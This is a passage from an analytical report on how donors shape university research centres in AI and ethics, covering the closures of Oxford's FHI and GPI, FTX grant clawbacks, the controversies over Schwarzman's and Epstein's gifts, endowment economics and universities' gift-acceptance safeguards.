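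The request was still a threat to academic independence. By agreeing to it, the vice-chancellor would have overruled the philosophers at a funder's request and moved control over hiring from the faculty to a director whom that funder had chosen to support. Florida State's economists had a similar complaint when their dean refused them a vote on the Koch agreement. Open Philanthropy's motives were very different from those of a donor who wants to screen professors, but a university that lets friendly donors bypass the faculty will find it harder to refuse other donors.

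The request was also unlikely to succeed. FHI had benefited when James Martin spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford, but Martin had given the university more than £70 million and had a school named after him. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million was a record for the philosophy faculty but less than a tenth of the £150 million that Stephen Schwarzman gave Oxford's humanities departments in 2019. Open Philanthropy also had little to gain by threatening to withhold the unpaid part, because the university was already forgoing that money by not letting FHI hire. It seems never to have tried this, and its 2021 grant suggests that it preferred to wait.

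The approach probably confirmed the faculty's view that FHI thought itself above the rules. Sandberg's point about missteps in communication applies here, although he doesn't mention this episode when he makes it.

### Was the faculty defending its standards or ending research it disliked?

The case for the faculty starts with its duty to control appointments. Open Philanthropy's money was turning one professor's project into an organisation of about 40 people, most of them not philosophers, inside a philosophy faculty. The faculty did not choose this growth, but it had to administer the contracts and answer for the staff. If it had let FHI hire whomever it liked as fast as it liked, a donor would in effect have set the faculty's size and subject. English law protects a university's freedom to decide its own hiring criteria, and a philosophy faculty uses that freedom when it insists on its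 usual criteria.

But a faculty can defend its standards without freezing fundraising. It could have capped FHI's size, put its own members on every panel or asked outside experts to review the research, and then told the institute what it had to change. The faculty has not said that it did any of this. For more than three years, it stopped the institute from replacing most of the people who left, even though the institute had money. Under the freeze, a first-rate scholar whose contract ran out in 2022 had no better claim to a replacement post than a poor one. Cherwell reports that Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform".

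The main evidence against a campaign to suppress the subject is that the faculty allowed similar work elsewhere. The Global Priorities Institute, which shared FHI's faculty, building and largest donor and also worked on longtermism, kept hiring. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy records in *Institute for Ethics in AI* that it launched another donor-funded unit in February 2021, a few months into FHI's freeze. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. So the philosophers did not object to research on AI or the far future, or to private funding.

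The faculty may have objected to how FHI worked. Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute "less zany" and more "academically legible", and its researchers published in journals that philosophers read. Defenders of the faculty can argue that it applied the same standard to both institutes and only the Global Priorities Institute met it. Critics can reply that a subject with no settled methods needs room to be strange, and that Oxford tolerated research on humanity's future only as ordinary philosophy papers.

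FHI's senior staff discussed moving it to the Faculty of Physics, and that attempt could show which of these views is right. If the philosophers merely lacked capacity, or thought that FHI's work was not philosophy, they should have been glad to see it go. FHI staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the plan, but Ough reports no proof, and the physicists may also have had doubts. Proof of sabotage would be strong evidence that the philosophy faculty wanted FHI to end, even if another faculty ran it. Without such proof, the evidence better supports the more ordinary explanation that the faculty tired of a difficult and fast-growing unit, stopped it from growing, and then had little reason to save what was left. Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef in which FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

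FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford, the surest way to escape the faculty, but valued the connection with the university too much. The governance team did leave, and Sandberg writes that it wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. The team's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more specific reason. The team's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at Google's AI company DeepMind, and Oxford would not let him hold both posts. The team also expected much lower administrative costs outside the university.

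Dafoe continued to co-lead the new nonprofit. A reader immediately asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee would study the regulation of companies like DeepMind. The group replied that it had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts, and it later published a policy. Oxford lost a leading research team through its refusal, and may have only been applying a personnel rule. But the refusal also prevented a conflict of interest that the team had to manage itself once it was independent.

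## What happens to a center when its funder leaves?

A center that depends on one funder can collapse when the funder leaves, even if nobody at the university wants to close it. The funder needs no special contract clause to leave, because a term grant ends on its own. The center then survives only if someone else pays the salaries.

### How a term grant gives a funder power

Suppose a foundation gives a center £1 million a year for five years, and the university uses the money to employ 12 researchers on contracts that end with the grant. The agreement gives the foundation no say over hiring, topics or publications. The foundation can still close the center in year five by not renewing the grant, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

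A grant's end date affects a center long before the funding stops. Under a five-year grant, a center that usually offers three-year contracts can offer them only to people who start in the first two years, because any later contract would outlast the money. Someone who joins at the start of year four can have two years at most. Strong candidates will often prefer a longer job elsewhere, and the researchers with the best prospects tend to leave early. By the time the foundation considers renewal, the center may already be weaker than when it was first funded.

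The university could take over the salaries, but if each of the 12 researchers costs £70,000 a year including pension and tax, this would add £840,000 to its annual budget. Permanent posts would commit it to that spending for decades.

Universities often subsidise a center even while its donor is funding it. In Wonkhe's *Research funding requires research capacity*, the Leverhulme Trust explains that charities do not design their grants to cover a university's basic infrastructure, so every grant also needs a contribution from the university. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* says that the director of one of the trust's centers will have to give a lot of unfunded time over the full ten years, and that successful bids have come with matching money from the university. A university that is short of cash may therefore save money by letting a center close when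 its grant ends.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), whose staff had criticised some of Open Philanthropy's main ideas, lasted from 2018 to 2025. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* says it started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* gives a slightly higher figure for the funder's share, £2,410,953 over five years (about £480,000 a year), perhaps because of a supplementary grant in 2019. GPI planned to spend this on three early-career research fellows without permanent posts, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

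Open Philanthropy made further grants in 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 grant was £2,065,000 for operational costs, and two later grants for the same purpose totaled £2,395,000. Its grants from 2018 onwards came to about $15.3 million, or roughly $2 million for each year GPI existed, excluding the 2022 grant, whose size is unclear.

Open Philanthropy classified the first grant as support for effective altruism, but by 2023 it placed GPI under its work on global catastrophic risks. GPI's own research agenda also broadened to include more work on AI and psychology. GPI may have been moving toward its funder's priorities, but its director at the time attributed the change to the people GPI had hired and its growing ties with researchers elsewhere. Interest in AI was also rising almost everywhere in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that the funder influenced the agenda.

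In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, the economist Eva Vivalt described taking leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI. She later resigned for personal reasons, and a colleague became acting director. As she was leaving, she wrote that money was less freely available than before and that this would change some decisions at the margin. But she disputed that GPI depended on one donor, writing that it had funders besides Open Philanthropy and that the grants listed on Open Philanthropy's website made GPI's income look more concentrated than it was. She also wrote that GPI had cut back a fellowship for doctoral students because it took up too much of its researchers' time, not because of money.

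GPI closed at the end of July 2025. The Global Priorities Institute did not give a reason in its closing statement, and no other public explanation is known. Several are plausible:

- **Money.** Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant was for four years, so it would have run out around 2025. The later grants make this weaker evidence than it first appears, since nobody outside knows how long they were meant to last.
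- **Leadership.** GPI had lost its director, and Vivalt had held a post in Toronto throughout.
- **Success elsewhere.** Vivalt thought it a sign of maturity that most research of this kind now happened at other universities, which would make a central institute less necessary.
- **The host.** GPI belonged to the same philosophy faculty as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which had closed 15 months earlier.

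A shortage of money and the loss of a director also make each other worse, because funders hesitate to renew a center that has no permanent leader and good candidates hesitate to lead one with uncertain funding.

A center's work can continue to have effects after it closes. Before it closed, GPI ran 20 academic workshops and a training scheme for economists, whose graduates took up 14 places at universities including Stanford, MIT and Oxford. One of GPI's psychologists, Lucius Caviola, became an assistant professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

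### Good Ventures leaves several subjects

In 2024 Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation behind Open Philanthropy, decided to stop funding a handful of research areas. These areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and it planned to keep increasing its grants in the others. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise. It also acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, particularly for work on global catastrophes.

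A small share of a large donor's budget can make up most of a small academic field's income. Open Philanthropy gives an average of about $580 million a year. Five percent of that is $29 million, enough for 12 grants as large as the yearly amount Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI received from its 2021 renewal.

There was no full public list of the areas. People who worked in them named the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp. Open Philanthropy named one subject its staff had wanted to start funding and now could not, which was whether digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own) could deserve moral consideration.

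Moskovitz explained that such subjects used up attention, energy and political influence as well as money, and he worried that work on digital minds would lead people to think that fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious. He did not think the work was worthless, and he hoped other donors would pay for it. Critics replied that the decision would discourage researchers from thinking about anything strange, including subjects that Good Ventures still supported.

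The effect on university research is hard to measure. GPI's final publication list includes nine philosophy papers on digital minds, and all the dated ones are from 2024 or 2025, so existing work there did not stop at once. But papers can appear long after the grant that paid for them. Publication lists also leave out the people who would be most affected, the researchers who never got a post.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider grants case by case in a few other areas, including research on humanity's long-term future. GPI, which had worked extensively on both, had closed two months earlier. Although a donor can reverse a decision with one announcement, a university would have to recruit a director and staff from scratch to rebuild such an institute.

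### When the money disappears

On November 11, 2022, the day the FTX exchange filed for bankruptcy, the team that ran Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor its promises. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) identified at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. University projects had received more than $13 million, about a tenth of what the fund reported spending by June 2022.

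The event hurt people differently depending on whether their money had arrived. Korbinian Kettnaker began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, counting on a $158,000 grant that the fund had not yet paid. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money. He could not, so he put his place on hold and left the next day.

In February 2023, the new managers of the bankrupt company FTX asked recipients of its contributions to return the money by the end of the month so that it could go to FTX's customers. *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* (Reevely, 2023) describes how three Canadian universities responded. *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* (Pollard and Randles, 2023) reports the largest known repayment.

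| University | Amount | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About $5.5 million, according to FTX's lawyers | Mainly pandemic prevention and research | Promised in September 2023 to return everything |
| Toronto | $492,119 | A platform for collecting researchers' forecasts of the effects of social programs | Was returning everything in February 2023 |
| Ottawa | $250,000 promised | Germ-killing plastics | Did not say |
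| Western | $150,000 | Resilient food sources | Did not say |

Vivalt was one of the leaders of the Toronto project. Within about two and a half years, she saw one funder go bankrupt and resigned from an institute that another had helped support.

Under US bankruptcy law, a company's creditors may be able to recover payments it made in the 90 days before its filing. For FTX, that window opened in mid-August 2022. FTX's lawyers dated Stanford's gifts between November 2021 and May 2022, and the fund had listed Toronto's grant by June 2022, so both universities gave back money from outside the window. Bankruptcy law also allows other claims to older payments, including claims of fraudulent transfer, and the universities may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. They may also have thought it wrong to keep money that belonged to the exchange's customers.

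Repayment can be worse for a researcher than losing a renewal. If she has already spent half of a $400,000 grant on salaries, she has to return the unspent half and find another $200,000 to repay the rest. A rich university can cover the gap, although none of the four has explained who bore the cost. Individual recipients had no such protection. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, and that many planned to wait and see whether FTX would pursue them.

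### Two Cambridge centers reach the end of their grants

The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year, £10 million grant to CFI was due to end in October 2026, and the university had started preparing well before then. The grant was the largest the scheme allowed. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a later invitation to Cambridge researchers, puts the limit at £1 million a year for ten years.

In December 2024 the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) offered a permanent post at CFI with a salary of £46,485 to £58,596. Caviola took this job after GPI. CFI gained another assistant professor, Dorian Peters, at about the same time. CFI's parent institute also runs master's and doctoral programmes, which give the university a reason to keep people who can teach.

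Other foundations pay for particular projects. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)* advertised a 12-month job on a program funded by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator. Such grants keep the center active, but each has its own subject and end date.

CFI has therefore survived, and the university now has more control over its core staff, but the center may be smaller. Even at the top of the advertised scale, two assistant professors would earn about £117,000 a year between them, less than an eighth of what Leverhulme paid. No donor is publicly known to have replaced the rest of that money.

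The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, also at Cambridge, kept its donor, the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest set up with Nicola Forrest. The foundation supported the center as the first in an international network that aimed "to re-balance power in a networked world" (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2022). The University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH* described a five-year program inside a humanities research center, with plans to help journalists investigate technology.

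In July 2026 the center joined the university's Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which works closely with companies. The institute's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026) announced a new gift of £3 million over three years from the same foundation. The gift's stated purpose still includes research to inform policy and strengthen democratic institutions, but the partnership will also help businesses adapt to AI, a different emphasis from rebalancing power. There is no sign that the foundation asked for the move, and the center's director, Gina Neff, presented it as another way to put research to use. Still, the center now has three years of funding instead of five, and will soon need to seek more.

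Some single donors stay far longer. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Humanities launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* describes how the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, which had supported a center for practical ethics at Oxford since 2003, then paid for a new institute to replace it. The center was as exposed as any in its number of funders, but its donor supported it for two decades.

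### What an endowment would cost

A center with a large enough endowment doesn't need to ask donors for more money to keep running. If the university pays out a fixed share of the fund each year, the endowment required is the center's yearly budget divided by the payout rate. A center that spends £1 million a year needs £1,000,000 ÷ 0.04 = £25 million at a 4% payout, £20 million at 5%, and about £33 million at 3%. The fund must also grow with inflation to keep its value, so if inflation is 2%, a 4% payout requires a return of about 6% a year, plus enough to cover fees.

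These sums are well above what most AI centers have received. As an endowment, CFI's £10 million would have produced £400,000 a year, instead of the £1 million a year it had for a decade. Open Philanthropy's published grants to GPI came to roughly £12 million, which would have paid about £480,000 a year indefinitely. That is almost exactly what GPI's first grant provided each year, and it would cover a handful of staff but not the institute GPI became.

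Universities raise endowments for academic work, but often for one person at a time. UK Fundraising's *Oxford’s vaccine research & development receives £3.3 million donation from Saïd family* (2020) reported that the family's gift and £1.66 million from the university were enough to endow the professorship of Sarah Gilbert, who led the development of Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine. At 4%, the combined £4.96 million would provide about £198,000 a year. UK Fundraising's *Oxford University to host Institute of Charity* (2019) reported a plan to raise a £30 million endowment for a whole institute, which would provide £1.2 million a year at the same rate.

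A donor can also let a center spend the capital slowly. If the fund earns 4% above inflation, £10 million would support an annual budget of £1 million for about 13 years, and £17.3 million would support it for 30. The larger fund would last for most of a researcher's career and cost about two-thirds as much as a permanent endowment.

None of these funds can protect a center from its own university, as FHI's unspent grant showed. Endowment income can also fall. If markets cut a £25 million fund to £20 million, a 4% payout drops from £1 million to £800,000. The center may then lose some posts, but it will not lose them all at once.

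An endowment can keep a center funded after its donor leaves, but it can also tie the center to a subject that researchers have largely abandoned. Suppose a donor in 1985 had endowed a center for expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules and were then among the most promising kinds of AI. Researchers later turned to programs that learn from data, but the money would still have had to go to expert systems. The university could have interpreted the term loosely, asked the donor or her heirs to change the purpose, or gone through a legal process to change it without them. A term grant would have ended on its own. If the donor had named "computing and society" as the purpose instead, the university could have changed subjects easily, but she would have had less assurance that anyone would study what she cared about.

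## Does it matter who the donor is?

A university can have full control over a gift and still have good reasons to refuse it. The donor may have made the money by harming people, or may want the university's good name to cover up what he has done. Many scholars would want to return an endowment from a convicted fraudster even if it left the faculty free to hire and publish as they liked. Oxford and MIT, which both have large AI projects, took money from Stephen Schwarzman despite protests about his business and his politics. MIT also took money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein after he had pleaded guilty to sex offenses. The two men's conduct is not comparable, and the objections to their gifts differ.

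### The protests against Schwarzman

In September 2019, three months after Oxford announced Schwarzman's £150 million gift for its humanities building, 42 students, staff, councillors, residents and activist groups signed an open letter against it. Cherwell's *Billionaire’s Oxford donation sparks protest* quotes their claim that Oxford would build the center with "the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". They accused Schwarzman's firm, Blackstone, of contributing to deforestation in the Amazon and of worsening a global housing crisis, a charge that a United Nations housing expert had made in a letter earlier that year. Blackstone disputed both charges, saying that the expert's letter contained factual errors and that the firm had no stake in the Amazon road at issue.

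The letter's signatories wanted Oxford to publish its checks on Schwarzman and explain how it had decided to take his money. One signatory group, Common Ground, wanted the university to reject the gift. The campaign also objected to Schwarzman's support for Donald Trump. By November the letter had more than 100 signatures. Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action* (2019) reported a further demand for an elected body of faculty, students, staff, alumni and local people to review donations.

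Oxford replied that its donations committee had approved Schwarzman after considering ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and that gifts must not influence academic freedom. The assurance about academic freedom addresses donor control, which was not the letter's main complaint. The committee's review is relevant, but outsiders cannot check it. *Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019) reports that Oxford refused to release the committee's findings, saying disclosure would "deter prospective donors". Jacob belonged to Common Ground, but he was quoting the university's own letter.

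The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, asked whether her critics really thought Oxford should turn down "the biggest gift in modern times". According to The Jewish Chronicle, she had approached Schwarzman about the project herself in December 2017, so the committee was judging a donor she had already courted.

The first protest was at MIT. In February 2019, 18 students, alumni, faculty and staff signed *Celebrating war criminals at MIT's 'ethical' College of Computing* (2019), a column in the student newspaper, The Tech. They criticised Schwarzman for advising Trump and for hosting the Saudi crown prince after Blackstone had received a $20 billion Saudi investment. They also objected that Blackstone had spent millions opposing an affordable housing measure in California. Much of the column concerned the speakers at the college's launch, especially Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary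 of state. The signatories asked MIT to cancel the celebrations and apologise for inviting him, and called for a boycott if it refused, but they did not ask MIT to return the $350 million.

MIT went ahead with the launch, and about 150 people protested outside, according to The Wellesley News. The provost, Martin Schmidt, had said that the launch would mark a historic moment and let many voices explore AI's effects on society (Associated Press' *Group At MIT Wants A Celebration For A New College Canceled* (2019)). Schwarzman told the Yale Daily News that gifts to universities regularly meet "small groups of naysayers", and that trustees and administrators have the responsibility and the long view to judge the gifts.

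The signatories of the MIT column asked how anyone could believe MIT's promise that ethics would be central to the new college, given its donor and guests. This argument applies particularly to AI ethics. A chemist's results are equally sound whoever paid for the laboratory, but an ethics institute depends more on public trust because others often cannot test its advice. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which occupies part of the building Schwarzman funded, has the same problem.

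Oxford's critics have since objected to other donors too. Protesters camped outside Magdalen College in May 2025 because it rented laboratory space to Larry Ellison, who had given $16.6 million to a charity supporting Israeli soldiers. The university's answer to such complaints has barely changed since 2019. In *Historic Eagle and Child pub set for revival amid billionaire-funded Oxford projects* (Kenney, 2026), a spokesperson again said that funders have no influence over research and that the committee must approve all significant donors.

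### Epstein's gifts to MIT

Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for it. MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate his gifts after they became public in 2019. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, counted ten gifts totaling $850,000, nine of them after his conviction.

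| Gift for the work of | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research | 2002 | $100,000 |
| Seth Lloyd, professor of mechanical engineering | 2012, 2017 | $225,000 |
| MIT's Media Lab, at its director's discretion | 2013 | $100,000 |
| Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the Media Lab | 2013–2014 | $300,000 |
| Neri Oxman, a professor at the Media Lab | 2015, 2017 | $125,000 |

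Nearly half of the money, $400,000, supported AI researchers.

Lloyd knew about the conviction and hid Epstein's name from the staff who processed the first gift in 2012. Epstein wrote to him that he was sending two payments "to see if the line jingles". The next gift, in May 2013, went to Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and MIT's fundraising staff noticed Epstein's record. Jeffrey Newton, the vice president for fundraising, at first told Ito that MIT would not take the money, but Ito pushed back and suggested ways to conceal its origin, such as having Epstein swap donations with another foundation.

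Newton then reached a compromise with Gregory Morgan, MIT's general counsel, and Israel Ruiz, its treasurer. MIT would keep the gift and accept more, as long as the gifts were anonymous, relatively small and unrestricted. Braceras and colleagues concluded that the three men wanted to protect MIT's reputation and to stop Epstein from using MIT to repair his own or gain influence there. None of the people interviewed could recall another case in which MIT had made a donor anonymous on its own initiative.

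The conditions worked badly. Epstein's foundation issued a press release calling him an "MIT Financier" and claiming credit for a project he had not funded. The limit on size was loose. By late 2014 Ruiz was willing to accept gifts of several million dollars, though Epstein never gave more than $150,000 at once. The gifts for Bach do not look unrestricted either. Epstein had introduced him to Ito, and the lab hired him largely because Epstein subsidised the cost. Epstein's money influenced who got a research post, which is a problem of control as well as reputation.

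The compromise also did nothing to limit Epstein's access. He visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 without the knowledge of MIT's central administration. By keeping the gifts secret, MIT made it very hard for anyone to object. Schwarzman's critics knew whom to protest against because his name was on the college. Some Media Lab staff warned Ito about Epstein, but most people at MIT could not have known about the gifts.

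Two Media Lab researchers resigned over Ito's dealings with Epstein, according to Higher Ed Dive, and Ito himself resigned on September 7, 2019. Ruiz gave notice that December, and Newton had already retired. MIT put Lloyd on paid leave, but he kept his tenured post. Braceras and colleagues found that the president, Rafael Reif, had not approved the gifts or known that MIT was taking money from a sex offender. He had signed a routine thank-you letter in 2012 and written "Epstein – Joi Ito" on a meeting agenda in 2015, a note he could not explain. The investigators found no policy breach, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors, but they did find "collective and significant errors in judgment".

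### What the released files add

Epstein claimed in 2014 that he arranged $5 million for the Media Lab from the investor Leon Black and $2 million from Bill Gates, but the law firm could not determine whether this was true. On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents on Epstein. The Tech's *New emails show Epstein’s ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* (2026) reported that Epstein helped coordinate Black's gift. In 2015, the lab's fundraiser asked Ito to find out through Epstein whether Black wanted to be anonymous. Epstein replied "send remindr" when Ito later asked him about the rest of Black's pledge.

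The emails also show one of Gates's advisers asking Epstein to tell MIT that a payment was on its way. This appears to contradict Gates's statement that his support for MIT was completely independent of Epstein, although it does not show whose idea the gift was.

Black's $5 million was almost six times what Epstein himself gave MIT. The three administrators limited only Epstein's own gifts, so their limits didn't cover what was probably his most valuable service to the lab, his access to richer people. According to Scientific American, donors whom Epstein had introduced also gave Harvard $9.5 million after his conviction.

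Epstein also supported individual AI researchers more closely than MIT's records suggest. Raw Story's *Unearthed Epstein emails contradict friends' claims they were unaware of crimes* reports that he eventually paid Bach's rent of $6,500 a month ($78,000 a year), as well as school fees and travel.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), puts his funding from Epstein at about $360,000 in *Goertzel vs Epstein* and says that roughly $100,000 of it came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing. But his own year-by-year list shows $100,000 in 2001 and about $260,000 from 2009 to 2016. Of the later money, $100,000 went to meet a requirement for private matching funds on Hong Kong government grants. Those projects received at least HK$8.9 million ($1.14 million) in public money, according to Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced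 financier's grants* (2026), or about $11 for each dollar of Epstein's matching money. Matching rules are often meant to show that a project has outside support, but here one donor's money gave access to a much larger public sum.

Goertzel writes that Epstein never tried to control his research and that he ignored Epstein's suggestions. If that is right, his case separates who the donor is from whether the donor controls the research. He still regrets having been part of what he calls Epstein's "reputational facade".

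### Should a university take the money?

The oldest objection is complicity, the idea that whoever takes the money shares in the wrong that produced it. Danny Dorling, an Oxford geographer, argued that accepting Schwarzman's gift implicitly approved of Blackstone's conduct. But a gift arrives after the harm, and refusing it would not undo any harm to tenants or forests. Complicity is a stronger charge when the money belongs to someone else. The universities that returned Sam Bankman-Fried's grants sent the money back to a bankrupt company whose customers had lost their savings. Nobody has a comparable claim on Schwarzman's £150 million, and the facts about Blackstone are in dispute. His critics' case would be stronger if Oxford's acceptance helped Blackstone continue the conduct they object to, but this is hard to show.

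The argument from reputation is that a donor gets respectability in return for a gift and can use it elsewhere. This applies whatever the source of the money. Epstein's case supports the argument best, because there is evidence of how the exchange worked. His famous friends and his gifts to Harvard reassured Ito, and his friendship with Minsky and the linguist Noam Chomsky reassured Goertzel. Each scholar who accepted Epstein made it easier for the next to do so, and hardly anyone checked. In November 2013 Ito heard that Harvard would not let one of its professors take Epstein's money, but there is no evidence that he told anyone at MIT.

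Schwarzman also values recognition. Jacob reports that he once abandoned a $125 million gift to Yale because the university would not name a building after a living donor. But almost every named building gives its donor some prestige, which is a serious objection only if the donor uses that prestige to hide or continue something bad. So this argument too depends on whether the charges against Blackstone are true.

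People usually worry that depending on a donor will compromise research, but it can also impair a scholar's judgment of the donor. Leslie Lenkowsky, who studies philanthropy at Indiana University, told the Associated Press that Epstein's money "blinded people". Morgan, one of the three administrators behind MIT's compromise, recognized part of this problem in 2017, when he wrote that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might doubt that MIT or the recipient could still judge independently. He and Ruiz thought this standard allowed gifts of up to $5 million a year. That limit may have been reasonable for MIT, but Bach's post depended on a few hundred thousand dollars.

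Some of the people who advised Ito argued that society is better off when money from bad sources goes to good uses. Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's co-founder, told Ito that he would take money from Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, "so why not Jeff". This argument is persuasive for Oxford, which had wanted a humanities building for more than a decade and had no other way to pay for it. It is much weaker for MIT. Epstein's gifts after his conviction came to $750,000 over six years, about an eighth of one percent of the more than $600 million that MIT received in donations in 2019 alone. MIT then promised to give $850,000 to charities for survivors of sexual abuse, which left it with no net gain from Epstein.

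Refusing a gift can also harm scholars who have done nothing wrong. Goertzel was struggling to pay his rent when he met Epstein, and few funders took AGI seriously. A rule against tainted money does little harm to a famous professor, because someone else will fund her, but it can end an unfashionable project. But accepting the money can also harm scholars. The Media Lab's junior staff had no say in Ito's decision and had to live with the scandal.

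Peter Salovey, then Yale's president, warned in 2017 against "political litmus tests" for donors. His warning is a good answer to complaints about Schwarzman's support for Trump. A university that refused money from supporters of an elected president would be taking a political side, and it would have trouble defending the freedom of scholars who disagreed. It does not justify accepting Epstein's money, since his conviction was public record.

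Some philosophers think we should start with the power a gift gives the donor, not with the donor's character. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of private power, which the public subsidizes through tax breaks but cannot hold to account. He still defends foundations that pay for long-term, risky experiments that governments and markets neglect. Early funding for AI safety research fits that defense better than funding for a building named after the donor. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), argues that even generous and useful gifts can be objectionable when they give donors power over people who should be their equals.

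In their view, the Oxford campaign's demand for an elected donations body would make sense even if every accusation against Blackstone were false. The same reasoning applies to donors with no scandal. Few people in AI safety object to taking money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who made their fortune from Facebook, but that does not settle whether one couple should have so much say over which questions the field can afford to study.

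## Which safeguards do universities use, and do they work?

Universities have good defenses against donors who want to choose professors or hold back papers, but much weaker ones against donors who only choose whom to fund and may not renew the funding. Some of the best-known rules are recommendations that no university has to follow, and some gift committees only advise the official who decides whether to accept the money.

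### Appointments

The best-known refusal came from Yale. In 1991 Lee Bass, a graduate from a Texas oil family, gave the university $20 million for a program on Western civilization. Yale was slow to start it, and Bass eventually asked for the right to approve the professors his money would pay for. Yale refused and returned the money in 1995.

Yale could afford to return Bass's gift, which was worth about half of one percent of Yale's endowment, then about $4 billion. A center with a single donor would have had to give up its whole budget to do the same. Yale was also partly to blame for the dispute because the program had stalled for years. Bass had a fair complaint, even if a veto over professors was a bad remedy. An agreement that required Yale to start the program by a deadline or return the money would have protected Bass without giving him any say over who taught.

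Many universities now prohibit in advance the kind of request Bass made. Higher Ed Dive reports that the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) drew up 56 principles on outside funding. UnKoch My Campus, which based its own model rules partly on these principles, adopts the AAUP's demand that universities keep "exclusive academic control" over hiring, promotion, research evaluation and the curriculum. Two associations representing research universities and their patent offices criticised the AAUP's proposals, but their specific disagreement was over intellectual property.

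A donor who endows a chair at Harvard gets no power to name its holder, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020). Harvard adopted this rule after investigating its dealings with Jeffrey Epstein. MIT keeps "sole authority" over hiring under its *General Gift Acceptance Principles*. The University of Oxford's *Donor Charter* (2024) promises to keep donors informed about the search for a post they have funded, but reserves the university's right to nominate the candidates and run the search.

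Under the University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), money does not count as a donation if the funder keeps control over academic appointments. This is weaker than a ban, because the university may still be able to take the money as a research grant or sponsorship. The procedures are stricter about conflicts of interest. A head of department who would benefit personally from a gift must disclose this early, and the fundraising director may limit their role in accepting it. A similar rule would have applied to the economics department chair at Florida State, whose retention was part of the Koch Foundation's deal.

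An all-faculty selection committee keeps the donor's people from reading applications and arguing over the shortlist, as they could at George Mason. But the committee can still guess what the donor would like, and the donor can still complain. In 2021 the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tried to appoint Nikole Hannah-Jones, the journalist behind the 1619 Project on slavery in American history. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What I Learned About Donor Power From Trying to Hire Nikole Hannah-Jones* (2024), the journalism school's former dean blames a donor pressure campaign for wrecking the appointment and thinks clearer guidelines for donors would have prevented it. Guidelines might have helped, but they can't stop a rich graduate from emailing a trustee. A rule for how trustees and deans should handle such emails would probably be more useful.

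Donors sometimes want to keep someone in a job. The Engelstad Family Foundation pledged $14 million to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas on the condition that its president stay until 2022, and withdrew the pledge when the university announced that he was leaving. UnKoch My Campus lists this among several cases involving donors other than Koch, along with a $50 million gift to Saint Louis University that gave the couple who donated it a role in selecting a center's director.

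After Florida State's first reform in 2013, the Koch Foundation could no longer block a job offer, but it kept much of its power because it could still refuse to fund the person who received the offer. Changing who sits on the selection committee would not fix this. The university needs to have the money, or be owed it unconditionally, before the search begins.

### Publication and disclosure

Barring funders from reviewing research before publication stops them from delaying or suppressing results. A $1.3 million contract between Virginia Commonwealth University and the tobacco company Philip Morris instead required researchers to consult the company before publishing or even discussing their findings. Cambridge does not count money as a donation if the funder has a right to privileged access to results.

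Such a ban protects papers that have already been written, but it doesn't stop a nervous researcher from deciding not to write one, or a funder from picking the projects. When BP agreed to put $500 million into an Energy Biosciences Institute at Berkeley, it got the power to decide which research proposals deserved funding, according to UnKoch My Campus.

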